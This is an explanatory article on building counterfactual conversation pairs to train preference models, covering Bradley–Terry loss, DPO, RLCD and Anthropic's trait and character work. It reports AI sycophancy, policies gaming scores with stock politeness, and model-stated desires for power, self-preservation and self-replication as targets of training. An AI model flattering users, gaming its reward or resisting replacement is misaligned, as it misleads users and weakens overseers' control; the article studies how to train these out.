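# Synthetic counterfactual conversations as training data for preference models

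## What a preference model learns from, and what a counterfactual conversation adds

A preference model, often called a reward model, is a machine-learning model that scores conversations with an AI assistant, giving higher scores for better conduct by the assistant. Developers use these scores to train the assistant. Preference models learn from pairs, usually two replies to the same message with a label marking one as better. At first people supplied all of these labels, and they still supply many.

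Synthetic counterfactual conversations are a newer source of pairs. A developer picks a trait, which is a describable property of the assistant's behavior, such as flattery or caution. The developer then has a language model write two versions of one conversation, called a counterfactual pair, with more of the trait in one version than in the other. Ideally nothing else differs. Steering means pushing a model's output toward or away from a trait, either by instructing the model or by changing its internal activations.

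### How pairs train an assistant

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the standard recipe in three steps. Developers first teach a language model to answer questions instead of merely continuing a text. Next, the model writes two replies to a prompt, a person picks one, and developers add the pair to a human preference dataset, marking the picked reply "chosen" and the other "rejected". They train a preference model on this dataset to predict the picks. Finally, reinforcement learning (trial and error guided by a score) adjusts the language model, called the policy, so that it produces replies the preference model scores highly.

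The preference model usually starts as a copy of that language model, with a small extra layer that turns its internal state at the end of the reply into one number. Nobody ever writes down what the number should be. The dataset holds only choices, so training needs a rule that links scores to choices, and the usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(score of A − score of B), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

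The sigmoid squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1 and turns a difference of zero into an even chance. Training then lowers the loss, a penalty on each pair:

loss = −ln sigmoid(score of chosen − score of rejected)

If the model scores two replies 1.2 and 0.2, the difference of 1 gives the first reply a 0.73 probability of being preferred. The loss is 0.31 if the person chose the first reply and 1.31 if they chose the second. In the second case, the correction to the scores is nearly three times as strong.

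Scores of 101.2 and 100.2 would give the same results, because the formula uses only the difference between the scores. Anything that adds equally to both scores cancels out, so a pair provides information only about how its two replies differ.

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes reinforcement learning in which the policy maximises the preference model's score minus a penalty. The penalty is a constant β times the policy's drift from the model it started as. It is there because the preference model is accurate only on replies fairly like those it trained on, and because a policy trained without the penalty may settle on a handful of high-scoring answers.

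The same paper introduced direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy on the pairs themselves, without a separate preference model. DPO replaces the score in the Bradley–Terry formula with β times the logarithm of the ratio between the probability the policy gives a reply and the probability the starting model gave it. Lowering the loss raises the chosen reply's probability relative to the rejected one's. Counterfactual pairs can be used to train a preference model or to train a policy with DPO, and faults in the pairs can affect either one.

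### Why ordinary pairs teach little about one trait

A label records which reply someone picked but not why. In *BA-DPO*, Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026) show how strongly a policy can pick up annotators' bias from such labels. They took replies from a public dataset, signed each one with a first name that suggested a gender and a race, and simulated sixty annotators who favoured certain names. The bias averaged about 1.0 on the scale of scores, the same as the gap in the worked example above. The policy used the names about equally at first. After DPO on these votes, it gave the favoured kind of name a probability of 0.96.

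Ferrara and colleagues also prove that votes alone cannot separate an attribute that makes replies better from a bias that every annotator shares, since both produce the same votes. Someone has to use information from outside the data to decide which it is. Counterfactual pairs can isolate flattery, for example, but a person still has to decide whether flattery is a fault.

Counterfactual conversations can help separate traits that tend to occur together. Suppose a preference model's score contains a term *a* for flattery and a term *b* for each extra word, and in every pair the flattering reply is also 50 words longer. The labels then constrain only the sum *a* + 50*b*. A model with *a* = 1 and *b* = 0 rewards flattery, while a model with *a* = 0 and *b* = 0.02 rewards length, yet both predict every label equally well. Another million pairs of the same kind would not distinguish them. Traits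 are seldom perfectly correlated in real data, but the problem is general. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) stress in *Reward Bias Substitution* that many scoring functions can explain the same preference data, whatever the sample size.

They also measured one such correlation in 14,375 replies by eight language models to Reddit posts whose authors other users had judged to be at fault. Replies that endorsed the author were about 125 characters shorter than those that did not, after allowing for the model and the prompt. This is the opposite of what one would expect if sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) always came with padding.

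The same doubt applies to counts from training data. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) examined 2,500 examples from a dataset used to train several popular preference models. When only one of the two replies used list formatting, people chose it 65.5% of the time, compared with 54.4% for technical jargon. We can't tell from these counts whether people like lists or whether the replies with lists also covered more material or came from better models.

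Rare traits are also a problem, because a pair helps to isolate a trait only if its two replies differ in that trait. If 3 replies in 100 flatter the user and developers pair replies at random, about 580 pairs in 10,000 will have one reply that flatters and one that doesn't, and most of those will differ in other ways as well. A stated desire for power might appear in only one reply in 10,000, in which case only about two of the 10,000 pairs would differ in that trait.

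### One business plan, rewritten twice

An invented example shows what a counterfactual pair changes. A user tells the assistant that he means to leave his job and open a café selling only cold soup. He has £20,000 saved, the rent is £4,000 a month, and he wants to know what the assistant thinks. His message and the assistant's ordinary reply are the source conversation. A language model then rewrites the reply twice, once with more flattery and once with less:

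| Version | Opening sentence |
|---|---|
| Original reply | You have clearly put some thought into this plan. |
| More flattery | This is a brilliant plan from a born entrepreneur. |
| Less flattery | Here is how the numbers in your plan look. |

All three versions continue with the same text: "Your savings cover five months' rent, before wages or ingredients. Few people buy cold soup in winter. Run a market stall for one summer before you sign a lease."

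The arithmetic, the warning about winter, the advice, the length and the level of politeness should all stay the same. Each opening has nine words to keep the length equal. An opening such as "This plan is naive" would be less flattering but also rude, and rudeness is a different trait.

If the developer marks the less flattering rewrite as chosen and the other as rejected, the preference model can lower its loss on this pair only by responding to the difference between the opening sentences, since the rest is identical. In the terms used above, the difference in length is zero, so *b* drops out and the pair helps estimate *a*.

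A language model can change more than the intended feature when it rewrites a reply. If told to flatter, it might also delete the sentence about winter, and the two versions would then differ in the quality of their advice as well. An off-target change is any difference between the versions other than the intended one. Bharadwaj and colleagues define their counterfactual pairs as differing "primarily" in the target feature, and they need the qualifier because the versions can also differ in other ways, such as length. In one of their illustrations, about the benefits of exercise, the plain reply has 9 words and the sycophantic rewrite has 24.

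In the cold-soup example, the reply that calls the plan brilliant and then explains why it will probably fail is a little odd. An assistant that really flattered its users would likely soften the warning too. Holding everything else fixed gives a cleaner comparison but may give a less realistic example of flattery.

### Where the idea came from

Researchers who trained text classifiers ran into the problem of tangled features earlier. A classifier trained to sort film reviews into positive and negative may treat the mention of a genre as evidence of a negative review, only because films of that genre got worse reviews in its training data. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, paid crowd workers to edit nearly 2,500 reviews to reverse each one's verdict "without making any gratuitous changes". In a review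 of a sports film, one worker changed the "worst" scene to the "wildest" and raised the rating from 3 stars to 8.

One of their classifiers, trained on the original reviews, scored 79.3% on other original reviews but only 55.7% on edited ones, not far above guessing. When trained on both kinds, it scored 81.7% on originals and 92.0% on edited reviews. The test reviews came from the same website and editing exercise as the training reviews, so these figures don't show how much edited data helps on texts from elsewhere.

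Each edit took a worker about five minutes and cost 65 cents, which gave researchers a reason to use language models instead. Howard, Singer and colleagues (2022) did so in *NeuroCounterfactuals*, and allowed looser edits than the human editors had made because they thought minimal edits led to simplistic changes. In some settings, classifiers trained on their generated reviews performed better than those trained on the hand-edited ones.

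*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) applies the idea to preference models. It uses a language model to improve a rejected reply or worsen a chosen one along a single attribute, then pairs the edited reply with the original. It also adds other pairs labeled as ties, to train the preference model to ignore the differences between the replies in those pairs.

### Who or what decides the label

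The simplest way to label the two cold-soup replies is to ask a person which is better. Lambert estimates that one human judgement in 2026 costs about a dollar or more, while a judgement by a strong language model costs less than a cent. He also offers the rule of thumb that human data are noisy but not very biased, while synthetic data are consistent but systematically biased. This is a rough guide rather than a measurement, and the signature experiment shows that human votes can also be heavily biased.

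A language model can judge replies in the person's place, which is called AI feedback. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) describes the best-known early case, Anthropic's method of the same name. A model is given a prompt, two replies and a principle from a short written list, and picks the reply that fits the principle better. The researchers trained a preference model on these picks for harmlessness and on human labels for helpfulness.

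Labels of this kind are post hoc, because both replies exist before a person or model compares them. Constitutional AI also has an earlier stage in which a model criticises its own harmful reply and rewrites it. The draft and the rewrite are close to a counterfactual pair, but Bai and colleagues used only the final rewrites, training the policy to imitate them.

A label by construction needs no judge, because the instruction that produced each version determines its label. *RLCD* (Yang, Klein and colleagues, 2023) labels replies this way, using opposed instructions. In the café example, whatever the model writes when told to flatter less becomes the chosen reply, and no one checks it. Lambert gives a similar case in which a model writes a poem about a goldfish twice, once under the rule that every sentence must start with the letter g and once without the rule. The first poem counts as chosen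 for a prompt that includes the rule.

This requires few resources and avoids asking a judge to choose between two replies that hardly differ. But a model may ignore its instruction or do more than it was told. In the goldfish case, Lambert thought the poem written without the rule was also the worse poem, so the pair differs in both obedience and quality. Labeling pairs this way also assumes that people would agree with the developer's direction, which is more likely for flattery about a doomed café than for, say, warmth.

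Some recent work combines the two kinds of automatic label. *Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges* (2026) describes a method for training small models to grade replies. One model writes a counterfactual reply meant to reverse the verdict on a stated criterion. A second model then compares it with the original in both orders, since such judges can favour whichever reply comes first. A pair enters the training data only if both comparisons agree with the intended label; otherwise the first model tries again, up to a fixed number of attempts. The check catches rewrites that failed to change the verdict, but a flattering rewrite that had also lost its warning about winter could still pass.

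## Defining the trait and choosing the source conversations

Before generating anything, the developer has to define flattery clearly enough to settle whether a flattering rewrite may drop the warning about winter. The developer also has to decide beforehand in which situations more or less flattery is better, and which prompts will bring it out.

### How the wording of an instruction defines a trait

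Suppose the developer wants flattering replies to the man with the cold-soup café and is considering two instructions:

| Instruction | A reply that follows it |
|---|---|
| Praise the user and his plan. | This is a brilliant plan from a born entrepreneur. But your savings cover only five months' rent, and few people buy cold soup in winter. |
| Tell the user what he most wants to hear. | Yes, leave your job. Five months' rent gives you plenty of time, and a café that sells only cold soup will stand out. |

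The first reply compliments him and then gives him the bad news. The second doesn't compliment him, but it encourages him to do something that will probably lose him his savings. A preference model that learned only to reject replies like the first could still give the second a high score.

*Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) separates sycophantic agreement, in which a model echoes a user's false claim, from sycophantic praise, in which it flatters the user whether or not the claim is true. *Sycophantic Praise* (2026) divides praise further by whether it concerns the person, the process or the outcome, and reports that most sycophantic praise concerns the outcome. The opening about the café mixes two of these kinds of praise, since "brilliant plan" praises the work and "born entrepreneur" praises the person.

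The choice of definition can reverse a result. *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* (Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) notes that Google's Gemini ranked as the most sycophantic model tested on a benchmark of whether models give way when users dispute facts, but as the least on a benchmark of validation and indirectness in personal advice. Ye and colleagues also asked 106 experts to rate 24 behaviours from −3 (highly non-sycophantic) to +3 (highly sycophantic). Unwarranted praise averaged 1.74, while conveying deference through tone or by avoiding criticism averaged only 0.21. The average ratings were very reliable, but individual experts agreed poorly with one another (a reliability of 0.18, where 1 would be perfect). A developer who writes the definition alone is therefore likely to classify some behaviours differently from many colleagues.

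An instruction can also introduce a second trait by accident. *Steering at the Source* (2026) uses pairs of opposed instructions to produce sycophantic and neutral replies. In one pair, the first instruction tells the model to focus on what would be most pleasing to hear, and the second tells it to be as accurate and helpful as possible. The replies will differ in accuracy as well as sycophancy, so a preference model trained on them could learn to reward only accuracy.

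Defining a trait with several wordings makes the result depend less on any one of them. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) defines each trait with five pairs of opposed instructions and 20 questions. It keeps another 20 questions for testing, which help show whether the trait also appears outside the prompts used to produce it.

### Which direction is better, and when

"Less flattery" could mean neutrality or criticism. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) distinguished the two by comparing an AI that affirmed users' views with one that stayed impartial and, in two of its studies, with one that argued back. All the AIs had the same instructions on tone and format. If a developer pairs flattering replies with argumentative ones and always marks the argumentative reply as chosen, the preference model may learn to reward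 disagreement for its own sake.

The better direction can also change with the situation. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) studied replies that risk distorting users' beliefs, values or actions, which it calls disempowerment. In one of its synthetic examples, a tired user who has a report due and hasn't eaten lunch asks the assistant to "just decide for me". One reply orders the user to eat and then work for 45 minutes. The other also advises eating first but leaves the decision to the user. A grading model classed the first reply as supporting disempowerment, but an ordinary Anthropic preference model scored it higher, at 0.838 against −0.139 for the second.

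Telling a hungry person to eat seems to do little harm, but the same decisiveness would be more worrying if the user had asked whether to leave a partner. Sharma and colleagues write that deference is not inherently a problem. A developer who always marked the less directive reply as chosen would teach the preference model to penalise some useful answers.

*When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) defines affirming a user as sycophantic only when it compromises independent reasoning or appropriate correction, so warmth, politeness and genuine agreement don't count on their own. This context-dependent definition seems closer to what people object to, but it is harder to turn into an instruction, because the model has to work out whether agreement is warranted before it can write a more or less sycophantic reply. Only human judgements can show whether people share the developer's view of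 which direction is better.

### Anthropic's trait preference model

In *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI*, Kundu, Bai and colleagues (2023) trained one preference model to discourage five traits. Their method extends Constitutional AI, in which a model judges replies against written principles. They studied only the text a model produces, and did not claim that a model that writes about wanting power actually wants anything.

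| Trait | One of the model-written questions | What one of the four principles favours |
|---|---|---|
| Stated desire for power | "How do you think you could become more powerful?" | Humility and avoiding unnecessary powers |
| Stated desire for self-preservation | "Does a human have the right to terminate your existence?" | Openness to change, even replacement |
| Stated desire for self-replication | "If you found out you could copy yourself, would you do it?" | Preferring not to replicate |
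| Risk-seeking | "Is there anything you would risk everything for?" | Caution |
| Insistence on self-identity | "Are you the same AI as you were one minute ago?" | Consistency with the philosopher Derek Parfit's views on identity |

The researchers wrote 44 questions themselves and used them as examples for a pre-trained language model, which wrote between 19,545 and 19,833 questions for each trait, nearly 99,000 in all. Pointed questions help when a trait is rare. If a question raises the share of replies that state a desire for power from one in 10,000 to three in ten, the number of random pairs of replies that differ in the trait rises from two in 10,000 to about 4,200.

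Another model then wrote two replies to each question. The researchers chose a model trained with only 250 steps of reinforcement learning for helpfulness, because models trained for longer give less varied replies. They did not instruct it to show more or less of the trait in either reply.

A third model, the feedback model, supplied the labels, as in Constitutional AI. For each pair it answered a multiple-choice question based on one principle, drawn at random from the four for that trait. The researchers drew principles at random because earlier work had found that a mixture made preference models more robust. They recorded the probability that the feedback model gave each answer and scaled the two probabilities to add up to 1. The result is a soft label, which can express a slight preference as well as a strong one. If *p* is the probability for reply A, the loss becomes:

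loss = −*p* × ln sigmoid(score of A − score of B) − (1 − *p*) × ln sigmoid(score of B − score of A)

With *p* = 1, this is the ordinary loss from the previous section, which keeps falling as the gap between the scores grows. With *p* = 0.7, the loss is lowest when A scores 0.85 more than B, and a larger gap raises it. With *p* = 0.5, it is lowest when the scores are equal, so two replies that the feedback model rates as equally good are treated as a tie.

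The wording of the principles also matters a great deal. One principle for power favours the reply with less desire for power and control, and another favours the reply that sounds obedient and happy to follow directions. These are different traits, since an assistant could have no ambitions and still refuse a bad order. Two principles for self-identity seem to conflict, as one favours "greater belief in the continuity of identity" and the other favours avoiding any suggestion that an AI has a persistent identity over time. If the first gave a reply a probability of 0.9 and the second gave it 0.1, drawing between them at random would give an average of 0.5, and the preference model would learn nothing from such pairs.

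### What the trait preference model learned

Kundu and colleagues tested the preference model on nine model-written datasets on subjects such as power, survival, shutdown and keeping options open. A typical question quotes a statement and asks the assistant whether it would say it. The possible answers are "yes" and "no", and one is harmless while the other is risky. The researchers counted how often the preference model scored the harmless answer higher. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time on most of the datasets and 45% on the survival dataset, where some questions have several risky answers.

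The 175-billion-parameter trait preference model did significantly better than two preference models of the same size trained on human feedback, one for helpfulness alone and one for both helpfulness and harmlessness. It also did reasonably well on traits it wasn't trained on, including narcissism and psychopathy. But answering yes or no to a blunt statement about power is a rather artificial test, and it doesn't show how well the model would compare two long replies that differ only in attitude.

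Preference models did better when the replies in their training data came from a model with 6.4 billion parameters than when they came from models with 22 or 175 billion. Kundu and colleagues tentatively suggest that two replies from a small model are more likely to differ in meaning, whereas two from a large model may differ mostly in phrasing, which would lead the feedback model to judge phrasing. They tried to get more varied replies from the largest model by making its sampling more random, but this had almost no effect.

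Performance also depended on the size of the preference model, and it jumped somewhere between 52 and 175 billion parameters rather than rising steadily from 6.4 billion. The 52-billion-parameter model did fairly well on desire for survival, desire for power and risk-seeking, but lagged on the other traits. These thresholds come from 2023 models, so they are a poor guide to how large a current model would have to be.

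This method is the baseline for later work in the field. It samples two replies and has a model judge them afterwards, without steering them to differ in the trait or keeping their length, tone and advice the same. The finding about small models suggests why steering might be useful, since a developer who can ask for a difference in the trait doesn't need a weaker model to produce one by chance.

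### One principle in place of twenty

Writing questions and principles for every trait takes a lot of work, so Kundu and colleagues also tried a constitution based on a single idea, roughly "do what's best for humanity". They expressed it in nine principles, one of which is to choose the reply that someone who deeply loves humanity would prefer.

For the cleanest comparison, the researchers kept the questions and replies from the trait experiment and had the feedback model relabel them under the new principles. The preference model trained on these labels did nearly as well as the trait model on some of the nine datasets and slightly worse on average. It did poorly on self-identity, preferring the harmless answer nearly 60% of the time. The researchers suggest that an AI's sense of identity is only weakly connected to the good of humanity, which seems right. The general principles appeared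 to work only in the 175-billion-parameter preference model.

The researchers also trained a version on 97,706 questions about a wider range of traits. They tested it on 500 comparisons where four crowd workers had agreed on the answer. It was better at identifying ordinary harmful replies than the preference model trained on human feedback for helpfulness and harmlessness, while the narrower trait model was worse. The narrow definition gave slightly better results on the traits it named, but the broad one covered more traits.

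Kundu and colleagues acknowledge that the broad principle leaves the AI to interpret what is good for humanity, and the interpretation will depend on culture and on the text the model learned from. The principle also works better for judging replies than for steering how they are written, because a model told to write one reply that is better for humanity and one that is worse could change the facts, the tone and the advice all at once.

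### Claude's character and personal guidance

Anthropic's *Claude's Character* (2024) describes a related method for training Claude to have traits such as curiosity and open-mindedness. The researchers wrote the traits in the first person, including one about not just saying what Claude thinks people want to hear. Claude generated user messages relevant to a trait, wrote several replies to each with the traits in view, and ranked the replies by how well they fitted its character. Anthropic then trained a preference model on the rankings.

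All the replies to a message were meant to be in character, so the rankings compare better and worse attempts to stay in character and do not provide counterfactual pairs. Researchers still had a large part in the process, closely checking how each trait changed the model's behaviour. Anthropic did not say how many messages or replies it used or how it balanced conflicting traits, and it gave no measurement of how much this training changed Claude.

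In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) published an open method, partly because the companies had not made the details of their methods public. They wrote about ten first-person statements for each of 11 personas, one of them sycophantic. A stronger model wrote the chosen replies with the statements in its instructions, and the model being trained wrote the rejected replies without the statements, so the source of each reply determined its label. Some of the prompts came from the existing LIMA dataset, and the rest were written to suit each statement. With the new prompts, training needed much less data.

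*How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (Anthropic, 2026) sampled a million real conversations and found about 38,000 in which people asked what they should do in their own lives. An automatic classifier labeled 9% of these sycophantic. Its definition covered much more than praise, including whether Claude was willing to push back, kept its position when challenged, praised ideas in proportion to their merit and spoke frankly. The rate was 38% for spirituality and 25% for relationships, but Anthropic worked on relationships because they had the largest number of sycophantic conversations.

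Pushback from users seemed to contribute to sycophancy. The sycophancy rate was 18% in conversations where people pushed back and 9% in the others. Anthropic identified how people pushed back, such as by criticising Claude's first assessment or supplying a lot of one-sided detail, and used these patterns to build synthetic relationship scenarios. Claude wrote two replies to each scenario. A separate instance of Claude graded how well the replies followed *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which sets out Anthropic's intentions for Claude's values and behaviour.

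As in the 2023 work, a model judged the replies after writing them. The standard was broader because the constitution covers much more than sycophancy. One reply could earn a better grade for being kinder or more careful, and the pair would then train for that quality instead of the intended trait. Anthropic's account omits the number of scenarios, the instructions used to generate them, and how the grades were used in training, including whether a preference model was trained on them.

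Claude Opus 4.7, trained partly on these scenarios, had half the sycophancy rate of Opus 4.6 in relationship guidance, and the rate fell in other areas too. Anthropic says it cannot tell how much the scenarios contributed, because many things change between models.

### Where the source conversations come from

Real conversations have the advantage of coming from people who wanted an answer, but they may not cover the trait. Sharma and colleagues found severe forms of disempowerment potential in fewer than one in a thousand of 1.5 million Claude conversations. The original reply need not show the trait, because a model can add it when writing the counterfactual pair. But the conversation must leave room for the trait, and a request to convert inches into centimetres leaves little room for flattery.

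The replies in real conversations can also be a problem. Many researchers use WildChat, a public collection of over a million conversations with ChatGPT. *Value Drifts* (2025) reports that WildChat's conversations about contested values are mostly neutral, and that 62% of a sample of 500 neutral ones were refusals by the older model that wrote the replies. One solution is to keep the users' messages and generate new replies, as the researchers did in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025). They still had to invent conversations about difficult mathematics, because they found no open dataset of real ones.

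Developers also can't rely on users' reactions alone to decide which direction of the trait is better. In a sample of 10,000 WildChat exchanges, *WildReward* (2026) counts only 1% of follow-up messages as positive, and it notes that some users complained when a model had correctly refused a request.

Privacy is harder to protect, because a counterfactual pair normally keeps the user's message word for word. If someone has described a divorce, the details go into the training data. Anthropic's guidance scenarios partly avoid this by carrying over patterns of behaviour instead of the original messages, with the drawback that the new conversations are synthetic.

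A developer can also start from existing preference data. *DRIFT* (2025) uses WildFeedback, which draws on users' reactions in WildChat, and UltraFeedback, which a language model labeled. The prompts and replies are ready to use and resemble the data the new pairs may later join. But they were not selected for the trait, so they may contain few examples of it, and data from real chats raise the same privacy questions as before. The existing labels may also reward the flattery the developer wants to discourage.

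Generated prompts offer the most control. Sharma and colleagues had a model write 3,600 conversations that might lead an assistant into disempowering behaviour. For each conversation, they sampled ten replies from a model told to behave that way. They then ranked the conversations by how often the model complied and kept 360. They used these to test preference models, but the same filter could select source conversations for training. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) points out that generated conversations also allow experiments that would be unacceptable with people.

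Generated prompts tend to be less realistic than real ones. *Believe It or Not* (2025), which uses synthetic chats to implant false facts in models, explicitly puts "coverage over authenticity". *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (Mehri, Laban and colleagues, 2026) compared 24 simulated users with real ones, on a measure where 0 means identical behaviour. Two groups of real users differed by 0.028 on coding tasks and 0.020 on writing tasks. Gemini 3.1 Pro, one of the best simulators, differed from real users by 0.246 and 0.466. The simulators were fairly close to real users in what they asked for and the background they gave, but less close in style and in how they carried a conversation forward. An invented opening question may therefore be more believable than an invented argument.

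Arguments between user and assistant matter for a trait like sycophancy, which often appears when a user objects. In *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?*, Huang (2026) found that real users pushed back after 20.5% of replies that challenged their position and 8.2% of replies that endorsed it. One GPT-based simulator pushed back 27.1% of the time in both cases. It objected mainly when the assistant was wrong, even if the assistant had just agreed with it. Two Claude simulators responded to challenges much more like real users, but they pushed back too often overall.

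If simulated users object mostly when the assistant has made a mistake, the conversations could be less realistic and the labels could be wrong. Giving way will often be the right response in these conversations, so a developer who always marks the firmer reply as chosen will train the preference model to reward stubbornness.

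## Generating two replies from opposed instructions

Once a developer has a definition and some source conversations, the simplest way to get a counterfactual pair is to have a language model answer the same message twice, under opposing instructions. Yang and colleagues do this in RLCD (reinforcement learning from contrastive distillation), which takes its labels from the instructions.

### How RLCD makes a pair

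RLCD starts from a language model that nobody has yet trained to act as an assistant.

1. Take a source conversation that stops just before the assistant's reply and make two prompts from it. The positive prompt encourages the wanted trait, and the negative prompt encourages its opposite.
2. Have the model write one reply to each prompt.
3. Label the reply to the positive prompt as chosen and the other as rejected, without comparing them.
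4. Train a copy of the same model on the pairs as a preference model.
5. Train the original model by reinforcement learning on the preference model's scores, with the usual penalty for drifting too far from the start.

The two prompts differ by only a few words. Yang and colleagues format the conversation as a transcript and add a short description in parentheses after the last "Assistant". For the man with the cold-soup café, one prompt could end with "Assistant (giving a frank response):" and the other with "Assistant (giving a flattering response):". The researchers also add the opposite description to the assistant's earlier turns, which increases the contrast.

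They give two rules for writing the prompts. The positive prompt should be more likely than the negative one to bring out the trait, and the two should otherwise look as similar as possible, so that the replies differ little in other ways. They recommend giving similarity more attention, because even small hints in the prompts had large effects on the replies. They removed many mentions of politeness from their descriptions after noticing that the policy quickly learned to raise its score by opening most replies with "Thank you" or "Sorry".

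Similar wording doesn't guarantee that only one trait changes. One pair the researchers used, "helpful, honest, inoffensive response" and "unhelpful, dishonest, toxic response", changes at least three. When they tried descriptions that mentioned only harm, such as "harmless response" and "harmful response", the trained policy often gave replies unrelated to the conversation. Irrelevant replies are rarely harmful, so the preference model didn't learn to score them lower. A developer who used only "frank" and "flattering" might likewise get a policy that speaks frankly about the café but doesn't help the user with it.

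The main argument for RLCD is that its labels are more accurate, although its examples are easier. A classifier usually learns a lot from borderline cases, but only if they are labelled correctly. Yang and colleagues illustrate this with a conversation about ruining someone's reputation. Two ordinary replies from a small model both helped the user do it, yet the same model, acting as judge, gave one of them a 0.577 probability of being better, a stronger preference than it showed for most pairs. Under opposed prompts, one reply called the idea bad and explained the consequences, while the other urged the user on.

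### What the preference models learned

Yang and colleagues used just over 40,000 source conversations for each of two dialogue tasks, harmlessness and helpfulness, and 40,000 premises for a third task, story outlining. They wrote 16 pairs of descriptions for harmlessness, to match the 16 judging instructions used in Constitutional AI, and drew one pair at random each time. Helpfulness had one pair and outlining had three. LLaMA models with 7 and 30 billion parameters wrote the replies, but the policy being trained was always the 7-billion-parameter model.

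People then rated 200 examples for each comparison of the trained policies. The two policies' scores add up to 9, so 4.5 is a tie. When the 7-billion-parameter model generated the pairs, RLCD beat AI feedback by 5.62 to 3.38 on harmlessness and by 5.88 to 3.12 on helpfulness. With the larger model, the scores were 4.71 to 4.29 and 4.51 to 4.49, so most of the advantage disappeared.

A simpler method trains the policy to imitate the replies to the positive prompts, without using rejected replies or a preference model. When the smaller model generated the training replies, people rated this method almost level with RLCD on harmlessness (4.49 versus 4.51) but far behind on helpfulness (3.27 versus 5.73).

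The researchers also tested the preference models directly, on 2,000 pairs that people had already labelled. The figures show how often each model gave the higher score to the reply that people preferred:

| Model that wrote the pairs | Source of the labels | Harmlessness | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | AI feedback | 35.6% | 60.6% |
| 7 billion parameters | By construction (RLCD) | 52.4% | 64.4% |
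| 30 billion parameters | AI feedback | 45.7% | 66.2% |
| 30 billion parameters | By construction (RLCD) | 55.9% | 66.7% |

Random guessing would score about 50%. On 2,000 pairs, the RLCD model's score of 52.4% means about 1,048 correct answers, while guessing would get 1,000, give or take 22. The model had therefore learned something about which replies people find harmless, but very little. A score of 35.6% is worse than chance, and reversing every verdict would raise agreement with people to 64.4%. Yang and colleagues suggest that a small judge asked which reply is "less harmful" may pick the worse one simply because the question contains the word "harmful". They also note that the judging instructions ask for some helpfulness, which can conflict with harmlessness.

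The preference model produced a clearly better policy even though its accuracy on the human-labelled pairs was close to chance. The replies in those pairs probably differ in subtler ways than those in the pairs it trained on, and a model that can't rank two similar replies may still give an appalling one a low score. The human labels could also contain mistakes. Either way, success in training a policy is weak evidence that the preference model agrees with people about replies of similar quality.

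### The relabelling test

RLCD differs from AI feedback in how it generates replies and in how it labels them, so comparing the two methods can't show which difference matters. To isolate the effect of the labels, Yang and colleagues kept the RLCD pairs and had a judge relabel them with the instructions used in AI feedback. They trained one policy on each set of labels and asked GPT-4 which policy gave better replies.

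| Task | 7 billion parameters: construction / judge | 30 billion parameters: construction / judge |
|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 86.0 / 14.0 | 54.6 / 45.4 |
| Helpfulness | 86.3 / 13.7 | 47.3 / 52.7 |
| Story outlines | 88.8 / 11.2 | 36.4 / 63.6 |

The small model could write a harmful reply on request but was bad at recognising one. The larger model was much better at judging replies, and on outlines its labels were better than labels assigned according to which instruction produced each reply.

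The outline result deserves some caution because GPT-4 was the only judge. When the same researchers compared ordinary RLCD with AI feedback at the larger size, GPT-4 preferred the AI-feedback outlines by 64 to 36, but people slightly preferred RLCD's. The outline result may therefore reflect a preference particular to GPT-4. The collapse of the advantage on harmlessness is harder to explain that way, because people's ratings of RLCD against AI feedback moved in the same direction.

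### Clean labels or ordinary replies

Instructions affect both which replies end up in the data and how they are labelled. In *RMBoost*, Shen, Xu and colleagues (2024) account for both effects together by showing that training on synthetic pairs is equivalent to training on ordinary, correctly labelled pairs, with each pair weighted by *w*. Ideally, *w* would be 1 for every pair.

When a judge labels ordinary replies, *w* is the probability that the judge gives a certain label divided by the probability that the label is right. If the judge gets a clear case wrong, the second probability is close to zero and *w* becomes huge. For RLCD, assuming the instructions work, the labels drop out and *w* depends only on the replies:

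w = [P(chosen | positive prompt) × P(rejected | negative prompt)] / [P(chosen | plain prompt) × P(rejected | plain prompt)]

Suppose a model would call the café plan brilliant once in 1,000 ordinary replies but once in 5 when told to flatter. The instruction makes that reply 200 times as likely. If the frank reply is 10 times as likely under its own instruction as under the plain prompt, then *w*, the product of the two ratios, is 2,000. The preference model then trains on replies that the policy would rarely write, and may learn little about the mild flattery that the policy often writes.

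RMBoost itself shows a model one ordinary reply and instructs it to write a second that is either better or worse, as chosen in advance. Only the second reply is then unusual, and the café pair would have a *w* of 200 or 10. Shen and colleagues report that preference models trained on such pairs predicted preferences better than models trained on other synthetic data.

*West-of-N* (Pace, Mallinson and colleagues, 2024) samples 64 ordinary replies from the policy and pairs the ones a preference model picks as best and worst. Adding such pairs to human preference data raised accuracy by up to about 2.3%, compared with roughly 1% for doubling the human data. It also helped more than adding pairs from RLCD or AI feedback, though the comparison with RLCD isn't quite even, because the model that picked the pairs was trained on human labels for the same task, while RLCD's instructions need no labels.

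Pace and colleagues also prove that if the picking model's probabilities are never wrong by more than ε, the chance that a pair has the right label approaches at least 1 − 2ε (80% when ε is 0.1) as the number of sampled replies grows. The error bound must hold for every reply, since searching through more replies gives more chances to find one that the model badly overrates. In practice, *Finding the Sweet Spot* (2025) reports that pairing the highest- and lowest-scored replies stopped improving the policy as the number of samples rose.

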